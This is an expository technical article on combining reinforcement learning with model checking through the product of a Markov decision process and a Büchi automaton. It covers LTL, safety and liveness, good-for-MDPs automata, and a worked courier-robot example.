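# Combining model checking with reinforcement learning through the product of a Markov decision process and a Büchi automaton

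## What the method does and the concepts it needs

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Model checking, which comes from hardware and software verification, systematically searches a model of a system to decide whether a precisely stated property holds. Both fields deal with systems that act step by step with no fixed end, such as robots or network protocols. Since at least 2015, researchers have combined them so that a system can learn to perform well while following rules its designer set.

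Model checking and reinforcement learning are combined because each lacks something the other has. A reinforcement learner maximises a number, which does not guarantee that a rule holds during or after learning. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, describe a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office while a loose electrical wire blocks the short way between two of them. The robot can walk the long way round, or it can try to fix the wire, with a 1/5 probability of disabling itself permanently. If the designer rewards every completed round, trying to fix the wire can yield more expected reward under discounting, which makes a reward worth less the later it comes. The shorter route brings later rewards sooner, and this can outweigh the one-in-five chance of never receiving another. The learner then maximises discounted reward, although the designer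 cared about the probability of patrolling forever.

Model checking has the opposite limits. It guarantees that rules are followed, but it requires a model of the system, as Baier and Katoen (2008) state in the preface to *Principles of Model Checking*. It also cannot choose among the many correct behaviours by a reward that nobody knows yet. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular* (2025) reports that work on several temporal objectives at once is extensive in probabilistic model checking, which assumes known probabilities, but very limited in reinforcement learning, which does not.

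The designer writes the rules as a formula of linear temporal logic, a logic for infinite runs. A translator turns the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads a run and accepts it if the automaton visits an accepting state infinitely often. The designer then forms the product of this automaton and a Markov decision process, the standard model of a system with actions and chance. Each state of the product pairs a system state with an automaton state. A policy that is best for the automaton's condition on the product yields a policy that is best for the formula on the original system. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) states this as a theorem for its version of the product. Before the reward is known, a solver computes the states from which some strategy satisfies the rules with probability 1, along with such a strategy. Learning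 starts from this result. A shield, which blocks or replaces forbidden actions, can protect the rules about what must never happen, but the rules about what must keep happening need a separate mechanism. If the possible transitions are unknown, the learner has to discover them as well. Finally, a model checker examines the learned policy.

In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) divided the problem this way early on. They first extract a permissive strategy, which allows several actions per state and wins whichever of them the system picks, and then run reinforcement learning within it. They prove that the result is correct and optimal for a fragment of the logic; beyond that fragment, it is still correct but may be sub-optimal. However, their system faces an adversary in a deterministic game rather than chance.

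### The courier robot

The numerical example is a courier robot in a building with five places: a charger A, a depot B, a crossing C, a storeroom D and a flight of stairs X. The robot starts at C. If it enters D or X, it can never leave.

| Place | Action | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A |
| A | go | C |
| B | stay | B |
| B | go | C |
| C | left | A |
| C | slow | B with probability 0.5, C with probability 0.5 |
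| C | fast | B with probability 0.9, X with probability 0.1 |
| C | rest | D |

The specification is "never X, A infinitely often, B infinitely often". The reward is 1 for each step the robot stays at A and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9. The reward is initially unknown.

### Markov decision processes, policies and reward

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a system with states, actions and fixed probabilities for the next state after each action. Hahn and colleagues define it as a tuple $(S, s_0, Act, T, AP, L)$. The system has finitely many states, which make up $S$, and every run starts in $s_0$. The actions make up $Act$. The probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ is $T(s,a)(s')$. The set $AP$ contains atomic propositions, the elementary facts that can appear in a specification, and the labelling function $L$ maps each state to the propositions that are true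 there.

For the robot, $S = \{A, B, C, D, X\}$, $s_0 = C$ and, for example, $T(C, \textit{fast})(X) = 0.1$. Three propositions are enough, one each for the robot being at A, at B and at X, and they can also be called A, B and X. C and D then both have the empty label, so no formula over these propositions can distinguish the crossing from the storeroom, even though the robot can leave C but not D.

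A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions in which every transition has a probability above zero. A strategy, or policy, is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, from the history so far; "strategy" is the usual word when a solver computes it and "policy" when a program learns it. A memoryless strategy looks only at the current state. For the robot, a memoryless strategy without randomness is not enough. At C it would make the same choice each time, so it would go left forever and miss B, or head for B forever and miss A, or shut itself in the storeroom. One bit of memory repairs this: the robot records which of A and B it visited last and heads for the other. (Tossing a coin at C between "left" and "slow" would also work.)

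Reward accumulates over an infinite run, so a plain sum may be infinite. The usual remedy, which Wen and colleagues also adopt, is the discounted return

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{k+1}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1,$$

where $R_{k+1}$ is the reward at step $k+1$ and $\gamma$ the discount factor. A robot that stands at A and stays forever collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. From C the same plan is worth 9, since the first step earns nothing and delays the rest.

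Q-learning is a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates, for every state $s$ and action $a$, a number $Q(s,a)$: the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step from $s$ by $a$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it applies the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right),$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how far one observation moves the estimate. The update uses no transition probabilities, only the step that actually occurred. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and all estimates at zero, the first stay at A raises $Q(A, \textit{stay})$ to 0.5 and the second raises it to 0.975; the values climb from there towards 10. If $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate and the robot keeps trying everything, the estimates at C approach 9 for "left", about 7.70 for "slow", 6.56 for "fast"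 and 0 for "rest". Trying everything includes the stairs and the storeroom, with somebody on hand to carry the robot back each time.

The resulting policy is to go left and stay at the charger forever. It earns the highest possible return and avoids the stairs, but it never delivers anything to B.

Changing the reward may not fix this. Suppose the robot earned 1 for every arrival at B that follows a visit to A, and nothing for staying. Starting from C just after a visit to A, always taking "slow" has a value of about 2.25 and always taking "fast" about 2.20, so the learner would settle on "slow", as the designer hopes. But with a discount factor of 0.8, the values are about 1.27 for "slow" and 1.43 for "fast", so the learner would prefer "fast". A robot that always takes "fast" has less than an even chance of surviving seven trips, and in the long run it ends on the stairs with probability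 1. The safety of the learned policy therefore depends on the discount factor, which the designer may have chosen for other reasons. Temporal rules can be translated correctly into rewards, but Hahn and colleagues report that an early scheme by Sadigh and colleagues has a counterexample, and that several formally correct schemes followed.

### Linear temporal logic and model checking

A requirement such as "B infinitely often" concerns a whole infinite run, and linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic in which one can write it down. An LTL formula is true or false at each position of an infinite sequence of labels. An atomic proposition holds at position $i$ if it belongs to the $i$-th label. To the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, implies) the logic adds two basic temporal operators. "Next $\varphi$" holds at position $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at $i+1$. "$\varphi_1$ until $\varphi_2$", written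 $\varphi_1 \, U \, \varphi_2$, holds at $i$ if $\varphi_2$ holds at some position $k \ge i$ and $\varphi_1$ holds at every position from $i$ up to $k-1$. The operators that matter most here are abbreviations:

- $F\varphi$, "eventually", is $\textit{true} \; U \, \varphi$.
- $G\varphi$, "always", is $\neg F \neg \varphi$.
- $GF\varphi$, "infinitely often", combines them: at every position, $\varphi$ holds now or at some later point.

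The courier's specification becomes

$$\varphi = G\neg X \;\wedge\; GF A \;\wedge\; GF B.$$

A robot that cycles through C, A, C, B forever satisfies it, while one that goes to A and stays there violates $GF B$. The order of the operators matters. $FG A$ means that from some point on the robot is always at A, which contradicts $GF B$. $GF$ also sets no deadline. The robot may spend a million steps at the charger between two deliveries, and more each time, provided another delivery always follows.

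The simplest property to model-check is an invariant, a condition that every reachable state must meet. Baier and Katoen's algorithm searches the state graph from the initial states, tests the condition at each new state, and stops at the first failure. The search stack then holds a path from the start to the failure, which the tool returns as a counterexample. With $N$ reachable states, $M$ transitions and a condition $\Phi$ of length $|\Phi|$, the search takes time of order $N(1 + |\Phi|) + M$. The robot's graph has 5 states and 11 transitions, and a search for violations of "not X" finds the path C, X. This path shows only that some choices are unsafe. For an MDP, one usually asks instead whether some strategy satisfies the formula and with what probability, and a solver that finds such a strategy exists can normally return it too.

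### Safety and liveness

The three parts of the courier's specification are of two types, safety properties and liveness properties. The distinction goes back to Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, who needed it for programs that run side by side. In his wording, a safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property that "something must happen". Much later, Lamport explained that he was generalising partial correctness (if the program stops, its result is right) and termination (it does stop) from Robert Floyd's work on sequential programs. Few of the programs Lamport cared about were supposed to terminate. His definitions were informal, and rigorous ones came later.

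Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supplied the formal definition of liveness, next to one of safety. A linear-time property $P$ is a set of infinite sequences, the ones that count as acceptable. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ elements of a sequence $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

$$\forall \sigma: \; \sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \; \forall \beta: \; \sigma_i \beta \notin P,$$

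where $\beta$ ranges over infinite sequences. Every violation is therefore visible after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. Baier and Katoen call such a $\sigma_i$ a bad prefix. $P$ is a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha \; \exists \beta: \; \alpha\beta \in P,$$

where $\alpha$ ranges over finite sequences. However badly things have gone so far, some continuation still satisfies the property.

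$G\neg X$ is a safety property whose bad prefixes are the finite sequences that contain X. It is also an invariant, meaning that it can be checked by looking at single states. Some safety properties are not invariants, such as Baier and Katoen's example of a cash machine that must not pay out before the customer has entered a correct PIN. Adding a deadline to $GF B$ also gives a safety property. "B at least once in every 50 steps" is violated once 50 steps pass without B, whereas $GF B$ is never violated at any particular step.

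$GF A$ and $GF B$ are liveness properties, because one can append the sequence A, B, A, B, … to any finite history. The same sequence shows that their conjunction is a liveness property. This needs checking because, as Alpern and Schneider point out, the intersection of liveness properties is not always a liveness property. For example, "eventually always A" and "eventually always B" are each liveness properties, but no run satisfies both if A and B are different places.

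The complete specification $\varphi$ is not a liveness property, because a history that contains X has no good continuation. It is not a safety property either, because the run that stays at A forever violates $\varphi$ without ever producing a bad prefix. Specifications that mix the two types are common. *Safety and Liveness Properties*, a set of lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, uses the example of a drinks machine that must first serve sprite three times in a row and after that serve beer infinitely often. The requirement about sprite is a safety property, and the one about beer is a liveness property.

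Alpern and Schneider proved that this kind of split is always possible: every linear-time property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part is the closure of $P$, written $\overline{P}$, the set of infinite sequences whose every finite prefix is also a prefix of some sequence in $P$. It is the smallest safety property that contains $P$. For the liveness part take $L$, the complement of $\overline{P} \setminus P$. Then

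$$L \cap \overline{P} = (\neg\overline{P} \cup P) \cap \overline{P} = P.$$

It remains to show that $L$ is live. Alpern and Schneider do this with topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets, but we can also prove it directly with prefixes. Suppose a finite sequence $\alpha$ had no continuation in $L$. Then all its continuations would lie in $\overline{P}$ and outside $P$. But if a continuation of $\alpha$ lies in $\overline{P}$, then $\alpha$ is a prefix of some sequence in $P$, which contradicts all its continuations lying outside $P$.

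For the courier, the construction gives $\overline{P} = G\neg X$ and makes $L$ the property "X eventually, or else both A and B infinitely often". This $L$ is weaker than $GF A \wedge GF B$ but has the same intersection with $G\neg X$, so the split is not unique. Alpern and Schneider also show that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties if there are at least two states. The useful part of the theorem is the closure, which captures every way a specification can be violated in finite time.

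Entering the storeroom D does not count as a safety violation, even though a robot there can never reach A or B again. The definitions quantify over all sequences of labels, including those the building's map rules out, so the history "C, D" still has the continuation A, B, A, B, …. A component that enforced only the safety part would therefore let the robot walk into the storeroom. Detecting the danger requires analysing the specification and the MDP together.

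Safety and liveness also call for different proofs. According to Alpern and Schneider, a safety proof uses an invariance argument, which shows that every step preserves some condition. A liveness proof uses a well-foundedness argument, which shows that some measure of the remaining distance keeps falling and cannot fall forever. When outcomes are random, the distance need not fall at every step. For example, an attempt at "slow" may leave the robot where it was.

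### Sure and almost-sure satisfaction

A strategy satisfies a specification surely if every run it can produce satisfies the specification, and almost surely if the runs that satisfy it have total probability 1. *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (2011) calls a strategy $\sigma$ almost-sure winning from state $s$ for an objective $\Phi$ if $\Pr_s^\sigma(\Phi) = 1$. The two notions can differ in an MDP, but they coincide in deterministic games, as *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) records, so Wen and colleagues did not need to separate them.

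The courier robot cannot win surely, because only "slow" and "fast" lead to B. "Fast" can end on the stairs, and "slow" can fail every time, leaving the robot at C forever. The chance of still being at C is 1 in 1,024 after ten attempts at "slow" and halves with each further attempt, so staying there forever is possible but has probability zero. A robot that alternates between A and B and always takes "slow" therefore reaches B infinitely often with probability 1, which means it wins almost surely. This does not depend on the success probability being 0.5. At 0.01, the robot would need 100 attempts on average instead of 2, but it would still win almost surely. Using "fast" even once limits the probability of satisfying the specification to at most 0.9, and using it every round reduces that probability to 0.

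In a finite MDP, any possible violation of a safety property has positive probability, because it occurs within a finite sequence of steps, called a bad prefix, and each step has positive probability. A strategy that satisfies a safety property with probability 1 therefore satisfies it on every run. Almost-sure winning is weaker than winning on every run only for liveness properties, where the solver can ignore runs that fail through endless bad luck because they have probability 0.

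The alternating strategy never stays at the charger, and its return is 0. Without any rules, the best return is 9, but the policy that achieves it satisfies the specification with probability 0. If the robot stays at A for twenty steps on its first visit and then begins to alternate, its return is about 7.91 and it still satisfies the whole specification with probability 1.

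## Translating the specification into an automaton

Whether $G\neg X \wedge GF A \wedge GF B$ holds depends on a whole infinite run, but the robot must choose its next action based on what has happened so far. The current state of a Büchi automaton stores everything about the past that still matters to the formula, so the robot can use it to choose. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* notes that most methods for learning LTL objectives begin by translating the formula into an automaton.

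### The robot's automaton

A Büchi automaton is a tuple $(\Sigma, Q, q_0, \delta, F)$. The alphabet $\Sigma$ is the set of letters it can read, which for an LTL formula are the possible labels. $Q$ is a finite set of states, $q_0$ the initial state and $F \subseteq Q$ the set of accepting states. The function $\delta$ maps a state and a letter to the set of possible next states. A run on an infinite word $w_0 w_1 w_2 \dots$ is a sequence of states $\rho_0 \rho_1 \rho_2 \dots$ with $\rho_0 = q_0$ and $\rho_{i+1} \in \delta(\rho_i, w_i)$. If $\inf(\rho)$ denotes the set of states that occur infinitely often in $\rho$, the run is accepting when

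$$\inf(\rho) \cap F \neq \emptyset.$$

The automaton accepts a word if at least one run on that word is accepting, and its language is the set of words it accepts. The automaton is deterministic if $\delta$ always gives exactly one next state, so that every word has exactly one run.

The courier robot needs four states:

| State | On A | On B | On the empty label | On X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$: waits for A | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | $q_0$ | trap |
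| $q_1$: waits for B | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_1$ | trap |
| $q_2$: round completed (accepting) | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | $q_0$ | trap |
| trap | trap | trap | trap | trap |

Suppose the robot passes through C, A, C, B, C, A. The labels are empty, A, empty, B, empty, A, and the automaton moves from $q_0$ through $q_0, q_1, q_1, q_2, q_0, q_1$. If the robot keeps cycling, the automaton visits $q_2$ every four steps and accepts. If the robot stays at the charger after its first visit, the automaton remains in $q_1$ and rejects. If the robot enters the storeroom at the start, the automaton remains in $q_0$ and also rejects.

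The automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. If X never occurs and A and B both occur infinitely often, the automaton never stays in $q_0$ or $q_1$ forever, so it visits $q_2$ infinitely often. Conversely, if it visits $q_2$ infinitely often, it never entered the trap, so X never occurred, and it read at least one A and one B between any two visits to $q_2$.

The four states also separate the safety part of the specification from the liveness part. The automaton enters the trap exactly when it has read a bad prefix, because it can still accept some continuation from each of the other three states. So "never enter the trap" is the safety part, and "visit $q_2$ infinitely often" covers the rest. The distinction between $q_0$ and $q_1$ gives the robot its one bit of memory.

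Some tools mark transitions, rather than states, as accepting. The robot's automaton would then not need $q_2$, because reading B in $q_1$ could lead back to $q_0$ along an accepting transition.

### How a translator finds the states

A translator can derive these states from the formula. Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018), in *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, use a function $af(\varphi, v)$, read "$\varphi$ after $v$", which gives the formula that the rest of the word must satisfy once the automaton has read the letter $v$. An atomic proposition becomes true or false depending on whether $v$ contains it. The function passes through "and" and "or" unchanged, and for the temporal operators it uses

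$$af(F\psi, v) = af(\psi, v) \vee F\psi, \qquad af(G\psi, v) = af(\psi, v) \wedge G\psi.$$

The liveness part $GF A \wedge GF B$ is equivalent to $GF(A \wedge F B)$, which means that infinitely often A holds and B holds at the same time or later. The construction for formulas of this shape starts from $F(A \wedge F B)$. Labels without A leave this formula unchanged. The label A changes it to $F B \vee F(A \wedge F B)$, which is equivalent to $F B$. The label B then changes $F B$ to "true", and the automaton visits an accepting state and starts again from $F(A \wedge F B)$. The formulas $F(A \wedge F B)$, $F B$ and "true" correspond to $q_0$, $q_1$ and $q_2$. The safety part $G\neg X$ stays unchanged until a label contains X, when it becomes "false", which is the trap. The derived automaton always moves from $q_2$ to $q_0$, even on A, but this makes no difference because the robot cannot get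 from B to A in one step in the building.

### Why guessing can fail

If $\delta$ allows several next states, the automaton is nondeterministic. This is harmless when the whole word is known, because one can look ahead to find an accepting run. In an MDP, the agent has to choose the automaton's next state before it knows the rest of the word, which depends on random transitions.

An automaton can accept exactly the words a specification allows and still give the wrong probability in the product. Suppose a fair coin produces the letters, heads or tails, and the specification allows every sequence. One accepting state with a loop would be enough, but an automaton can also guess the next letter. After the first letter, it moves to either of two accepting states, "heads next" or "tails next". If the next letter matches the guess, it again moves to either of the two; otherwise, it enters a trap.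 This automaton accepts every word, because for any sequence of tosses, some run guesses correctly every time. In the product with the coin, however, the guess comes before the toss, so no strategy can guess correctly with probability above 1/2. The chance of surviving twenty guesses is about one in a million, and the chance of surviving forever is 0. The product therefore gives probability 0 for a specification that the coin satisfies with probability 1.

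*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) uses an automaton of this kind to distinguish two probabilities. The semantic probability is the highest probability, over all strategies, that the MDP produces a word in the automaton's language. The syntactic probability is the highest probability of an accepting run in the product. The syntactic probability is never larger, because an accepting run proves that the word belongs to the language. An unsuitable automaton therefore cannot make a solver overestimate a strategy's probability of satisfying the specification, but it can make the solver report that no winning strategy exists when there is one.

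An automaton is good-for-MDPs if the two probabilities are equal for every MDP. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) describes this as nondeterminism that "does not prevent the player from maximizing the probability of generating an accepting run". Every deterministic automaton has this property. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) shows how large the effect of lacking it can be, using two automata for "infinitely many g or infinitely many b", a condition that every word over these two letters satisfies. For the same random source of letters, the probability of an accepting run in the product is 0 with the nondeterministic automaton and 1 with the deterministic one.

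Some guesses do no harm in an MDP. For example, an automaton for $GF a \vee GF b$ may guess which letter will recur and then check only for that one. In a finite MDP, a strategy can delay this guess until the run enters a part of the MDP that it will never leave, then choose a letter that recurs there. In a game, an opponent could respond by producing only the other letter, so games need automata that meet a stricter condition called good-for-games.

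### Which automaton to use

A deterministic Büchi automaton is the simplest choice. It involves no guessing and has a single set of states to revisit. However, some LTL formulas have no such automaton, and the standard example is $FG\,a$, "from some point on always a". Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the words over a and b that contain finitely many b. It accepts the word a, a, a, …, so it visits an accepting state after some number $n_1$ of letters. The word that continues with one b and then only a also has finitely many b, so the automaton visits an accepting state again after $n_2$ further a. Repeating the argument yields

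$$a^{n_1}\, b\, a^{n_2}\, b\, a^{n_3}\, b \dots$$

Since the automaton is deterministic, its run on each prefix does not depend on what follows. It therefore visits accepting states infinitely often on this word and accepts it, even though b occurs infinitely often.

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton can recognize $FG\,a$. Its states are split into an initial part with no accepting states and a deterministic part with all the accepting states, which a run never leaves after entering. For $FG\,a$, the initial part is a single state that loops on every letter and, on reading a, can also jump to an accepting state. The accepting state loops on a and goes to a trap on b. In the product, the jump becomes an extra choice for the strategy, which should take it only once the system can stay at a forever.

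A limit-deterministic automaton is not always good-for-MDPs. If the coin automaton guessed only once and accepted everything after a correct guess, it would be limit-deterministic, but the product would give probability 1/2 instead of 1. The usual constructions avoid such cases. Esparza and colleagues, for example, make the initial part deterministic as well, so the jump is the only nondeterministic step in an accepting run.

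Good-for-MDPs automata need not be limit-deterministic. In their 2019 paper, Hahn and colleagues construct "slim" Büchi automata, in which each state has at most two successors for each letter. They also show how to use a game to test an automaton from an ordinary translator. One player moves through an automaton known to be good-for-MDPs, and the other has to match each move in the candidate automaton without seeing future letters. If the second player can produce an accepting run whenever the first does, and both automata have the same language, the candidate is also good-for-MDPs.

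Deterministic automata can also cover all of LTL if their acceptance condition is richer. A Rabin automaton has pairs of state sets $(R_i, G_i)$ and accepts a run $\rho$ if, for at least one pair,

$$\inf(\rho) \cap R_i = \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad \inf(\rho) \cap G_i \neq \emptyset.$$

For $FG\,a$, two states are enough, one for "the last letter was a" and one for "the last letter was b". The only pair has the b state in $R_1$ and the a state in $G_1$. A parity automaton gives each state a number and accepts if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even (in some tools, odd). Here the b state would get 1 and the a state would get 0.

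Deterministic Rabin and parity automata require no guessing, but the solver has to track which events must eventually stop as well as which must recur. They are also awkward for learning. Hahn and colleagues reported in 2022 that early attempts to turn Rabin conditions directly into rewards failed, and that good-for-MDPs Büchi automata can repair those attempts.

The table compares worst-case sizes, where $n$ is the length of the formula and $O(n)$ stands for at most a constant times $n$.

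| Automaton | Covers all of LTL | Good-for-MDPs | States in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondeterministic Büchi | yes | not always | $2^{O(n)}$ |
| Deterministic Büchi | no | yes | $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ |
| Limit-deterministic Büchi | yes | with a suitable construction | $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ |
| Deterministic Rabin | yes | yes | $2^{2^{O(n)}}$, with at most $2^n$ pairs |
| Deterministic parity | yes | yes | $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ |

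Esparza and colleagues obtain the bounds for nondeterministic Büchi, limit-deterministic Büchi and Rabin automata from a single theorem. Translating LTL into a limit-deterministic automaton and then into a parity automaton guarantees only a triple exponential bound, because the second step can add an exponential blow-up. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) reduces this bound to a double exponential by removing redundant states.

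Restricted guessing thus cannot have an advantage in the worst case. Hahn and colleagues explain in their 2019 paper that model checking an MDP takes time polynomial in the size of the product, so a smaller good-for-MDPs automaton would violate a proven lower bound for checking MDPs against LTL. The reason to use limit-deterministic automata is their simple acceptance condition.

Automata are often far smaller than the bounds. The courier's formula has eight subformulas of the kind that Esparza and colleagues count, so $af$ could produce at most $2^{2^8} = 2^{256}$ formulas, but four states are enough for its automaton.

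Hahn and colleagues also tested 1,000 random LTL formulas over four propositions. The general-purpose translator SPOT produced a deterministic Büchi automaton for 315 of them. For another 115, the matching game or a refinement of it showed that SPOT's nondeterministic automaton was good-for-MDPs. The test failed for 501, which leaves open whether their automata are suitable, and ran out of time for 69. Across the 115, SPOT's automata had about 15 states on average, compared with about 46 for limit-deterministic ones from the translator Owl. But the average ratio between the two sizes was close to 1, so a few large automata must account for most of the difference. Random formulas may differ from those engineers write.

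The choice is easy for the courier, whose specification has a very small deterministic Büchi automaton. For a formula like $FG\,a$, a limit-deterministic or other good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton is the natural choice when the environment is random rather than adversarial.

### Equivalent automata can learn differently

Two good-for-MDPs automata for the same formula give the same optimal probability, but a learner may find the optimal strategy with one and not with the other. A solver can easily identify the right nondeterministic choices by working backwards from the accepting parts of the product. A learner without a model has to try the choices, and its early samples may lead it to favor the wrong ones.

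*Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool of the same name that takes a finite model and either an automaton or an LTL formula. If given a formula, the tool uses an external translator to convert it into an automaton. It then runs a reinforcement learning algorithm such as Q-learning and uses a model checker to compute the probability that the learned strategy satisfies the objective. Users who supply their own automaton are responsible for making sure that it is good-for-MDPs.

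The experiment used two nondeterministic Büchi automata for $FG\,x \vee GF\,y$. One makes it easy for the learner to commit too early to "always x from now on", while the other is more tolerant. The model had 108 decision nodes in two long chains, and chance determined which chain the learner entered. In one chain, the learner saw many x at first and then only y; in the other, the order was reversed. After 2,000 episodes, Q-learning with the more tolerant automaton reliably found a strategy that satisfied the objective with probability 1. With the other automaton, it mostly learned strategies that succeeded with probability 0.5. The tool's developers designed the model to test this mistake, so the result shows that the effect exists but not how common it is.

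A learner can do better with a larger automaton. In one example in the 2019 paper, a learner found the optimal policy with a slim automaton of 275 states and failed with a limit-deterministic one of 7 states under the same settings. The slim automaton offered fewer choices at each step. In another example, where the objective was "eventually always odd", the learner did reliably well with a slim automaton of 4 states but not with a limit-deterministic one of 3. The extra state allowed the jump only after two odd values in a row, which prevented many premature jumps.

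If a solver has already computed a winning strategy, it has also resolved the automaton's nondeterministic choices, so this problem mainly affects learners that start without such a strategy. The problem does not arise with a deterministic automaton.

### Checking the translation

A correct translator can still receive the wrong formula, and later results will be correct only for that formula. It therefore helps to test the automaton on words that it should obviously accept or reject. Words with a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever are convenient, because one can evaluate an LTL formula on them by hand. For the courier, the automaton should accept the loop C, A, C, B, even after a thousand initial steps at C. It should reject the word if A or B is removed from the loop, or if X is added to the beginning. Each test changes one thing, so a wrong verdict indicates which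 part of the formula is at fault.

Esparza and colleagues give an example of an error that such a test would catch. The formula $FG((a\,U\,b) \vee c)$ requires b to hold eventually whenever c does not hold. A construction meant for formulas without "until" produces an automaton that treats $a\,U\,b$ as "a holds until b, or forever". The automaton therefore accepts the word consisting only of a, which does not satisfy the formula.

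A strategy can also satisfy a formula for an unintended reason, which is called vacuous satisfaction. Suppose the designer had written $G(A \rightarrow F B)$, "every visit to A is followed by a visit to B". A robot that goes straight into the storeroom never visits A, so it satisfies this formula on every run without delivering anything. The designer can detect this by replacing $F B$ with "false" and checking the same strategy again. If the strategy still satisfies the formula, the requirement to visit B made no difference. Adding $GF A$ to the specification prevents this by requiring the robot to visit A infinitely often.

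An idle condition is not always a mistake. In one of Mungojerrie's examples, a gambler starts with 5 units, wants to reach 7, and must stop if her wealth falls to 1 more than once. The optimal strategy never lets her wealth fall to 1, so it succeeds with probability 5/7, the same as without the stopping rule.

Wrong labels are harder to find because the automaton reads only labels, not places. Suppose a faulty map also attaches the label B to the crossing C. The robot can then alternate between A and C, and the automaton reaches $q_2$ in every round even though the robot never visits the depot. Tests written as sequences of labels cannot reveal this error. The designer has to start from paths through the building and use the labelling function to generate the words.

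A missing label can go unnoticed for longer. If the stairs were missing the label X, the solver would still reject "fast", because a robot stuck on the stairs can never reach A or B again. But the automaton would no longer enter the trap when the robot reached the stairs, so a shield that enforced only the safety part would let the robot take them.

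## Building the product and deciding who the opponent is

At the crossing C, the robot needs to know where it is and which place is due. The MDP describes where each action can take the robot, and the automaton tracks which place is due. The product runs the two in step, so each of its states pairs a place with an automaton state. Satisfying the formula then means visiting a certain set of these pairs infinitely often.

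### The definition and the robot's table

Let $M = (S, s_0, Act, T, AP, L)$ be an MDP and $\mathcal{A} = (\Sigma, Q, q_0, \delta, F)$ a deterministic Büchi automaton that reads the labels of $M$. Because the automaton is deterministic, $\delta(q,v)$ can stand for the one state that follows $q$ on the letter $v$. The product $M \times \mathcal{A}$ has the following parts:

- The states are the pairs in $S \times Q$.
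- The initial state is $(s_0, \delta(q_0, L(s_0)))$, because the automaton reads the label of the starting place before the system moves.
- The actions available in $(s,q)$ are those available in $s$.
- The accepting set is $S \times F$, all pairs whose automaton state is accepting.

The transition probabilities are

$$T^\times((s,q),a)((s',q')) = \begin{cases} T(s,a)(s') & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

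For each $s'$, exactly one $q'$ meets the condition. The outcomes of an action therefore keep their probabilities, which still sum to 1.

The robot starts in $(C,q_0)$, since C has the empty label and $q_0$ loops on it. Going left takes it to A, whose label moves the automaton to $q_1$, so the next pair is $(A,q_1)$. A program can build the product by following every action in this way from the initial state. Of the $5 \times 4 = 20$ possible pairs, it reaches 8, with 17 state-action pairs between them. (At D and X the only action is to stay.)

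| Product state | Action | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| $(C,q_0)$ | left | $(A,q_1)$ |
| $(C,q_0)$ | slow | $(B,q_0)$ with 0.5, $(C,q_0)$ with 0.5 |
| $(C,q_0)$ | fast | $(B,q_0)$ with 0.9, $(X,\text{trap})$ with 0.1 |
| $(C,q_0)$ | rest | $(D,q_0)$ |
| $(A,q_1)$ | stay | $(A,q_1)$ |
| $(A,q_1)$ | go | $(C,q_1)$ |
| $(C,q_1)$ | left | $(A,q_1)$ |
| $(C,q_1)$ | slow | $(B,q_2)$ with 0.5, $(C,q_1)$ with 0.5 |
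| $(C,q_1)$ | fast | $(B,q_2)$ with 0.9, $(X,\text{trap})$ with 0.1 |
| $(C,q_1)$ | rest | $(D,q_1)$ |
| $(B,q_2)$, accepting | stay | $(B,q_0)$ |
| $(B,q_2)$, accepting | go | $(C,q_0)$ |
| $(B,q_0)$ | stay | $(B,q_0)$ |
| $(B,q_0)$ | go | $(C,q_0)$ |
| $(D,q_0)$ | stay | $(D,q_0)$ |
| $(D,q_1)$ | stay | $(D,q_1)$ |
| $(X,\text{trap})$ | stay | $(X,\text{trap})$ |

The only accepting state is $(B,q_2)$. The other 12 pairs never occur. For example, $(A,q_0)$ would mean that the automaton is still waiting for A just after reading it, and $q_2$ can occur only at B because only that label leads to it.

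The crossing appears twice, as $(C,q_0)$ when A is due and as $(C,q_1)$ when B is due. Both states offer the same actions with the same probabilities. A successful "slow" from $(C,q_1)$ completes a round, but from $(C,q_0)$ it leads only to $(B,q_0)$, because a trip to the depot before the charger does not count. The reward also carries over, so staying in $(A,q_1)$ earns 1 because the robot is at A.

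Papers differ on which label moves the automaton. The definition above uses the label of the state being entered, as does *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013). *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the label of the state being left and starts the product in $(s_0,q_0)$. Hahn and colleagues (2019) attach labels to transitions, which covers both conventions.

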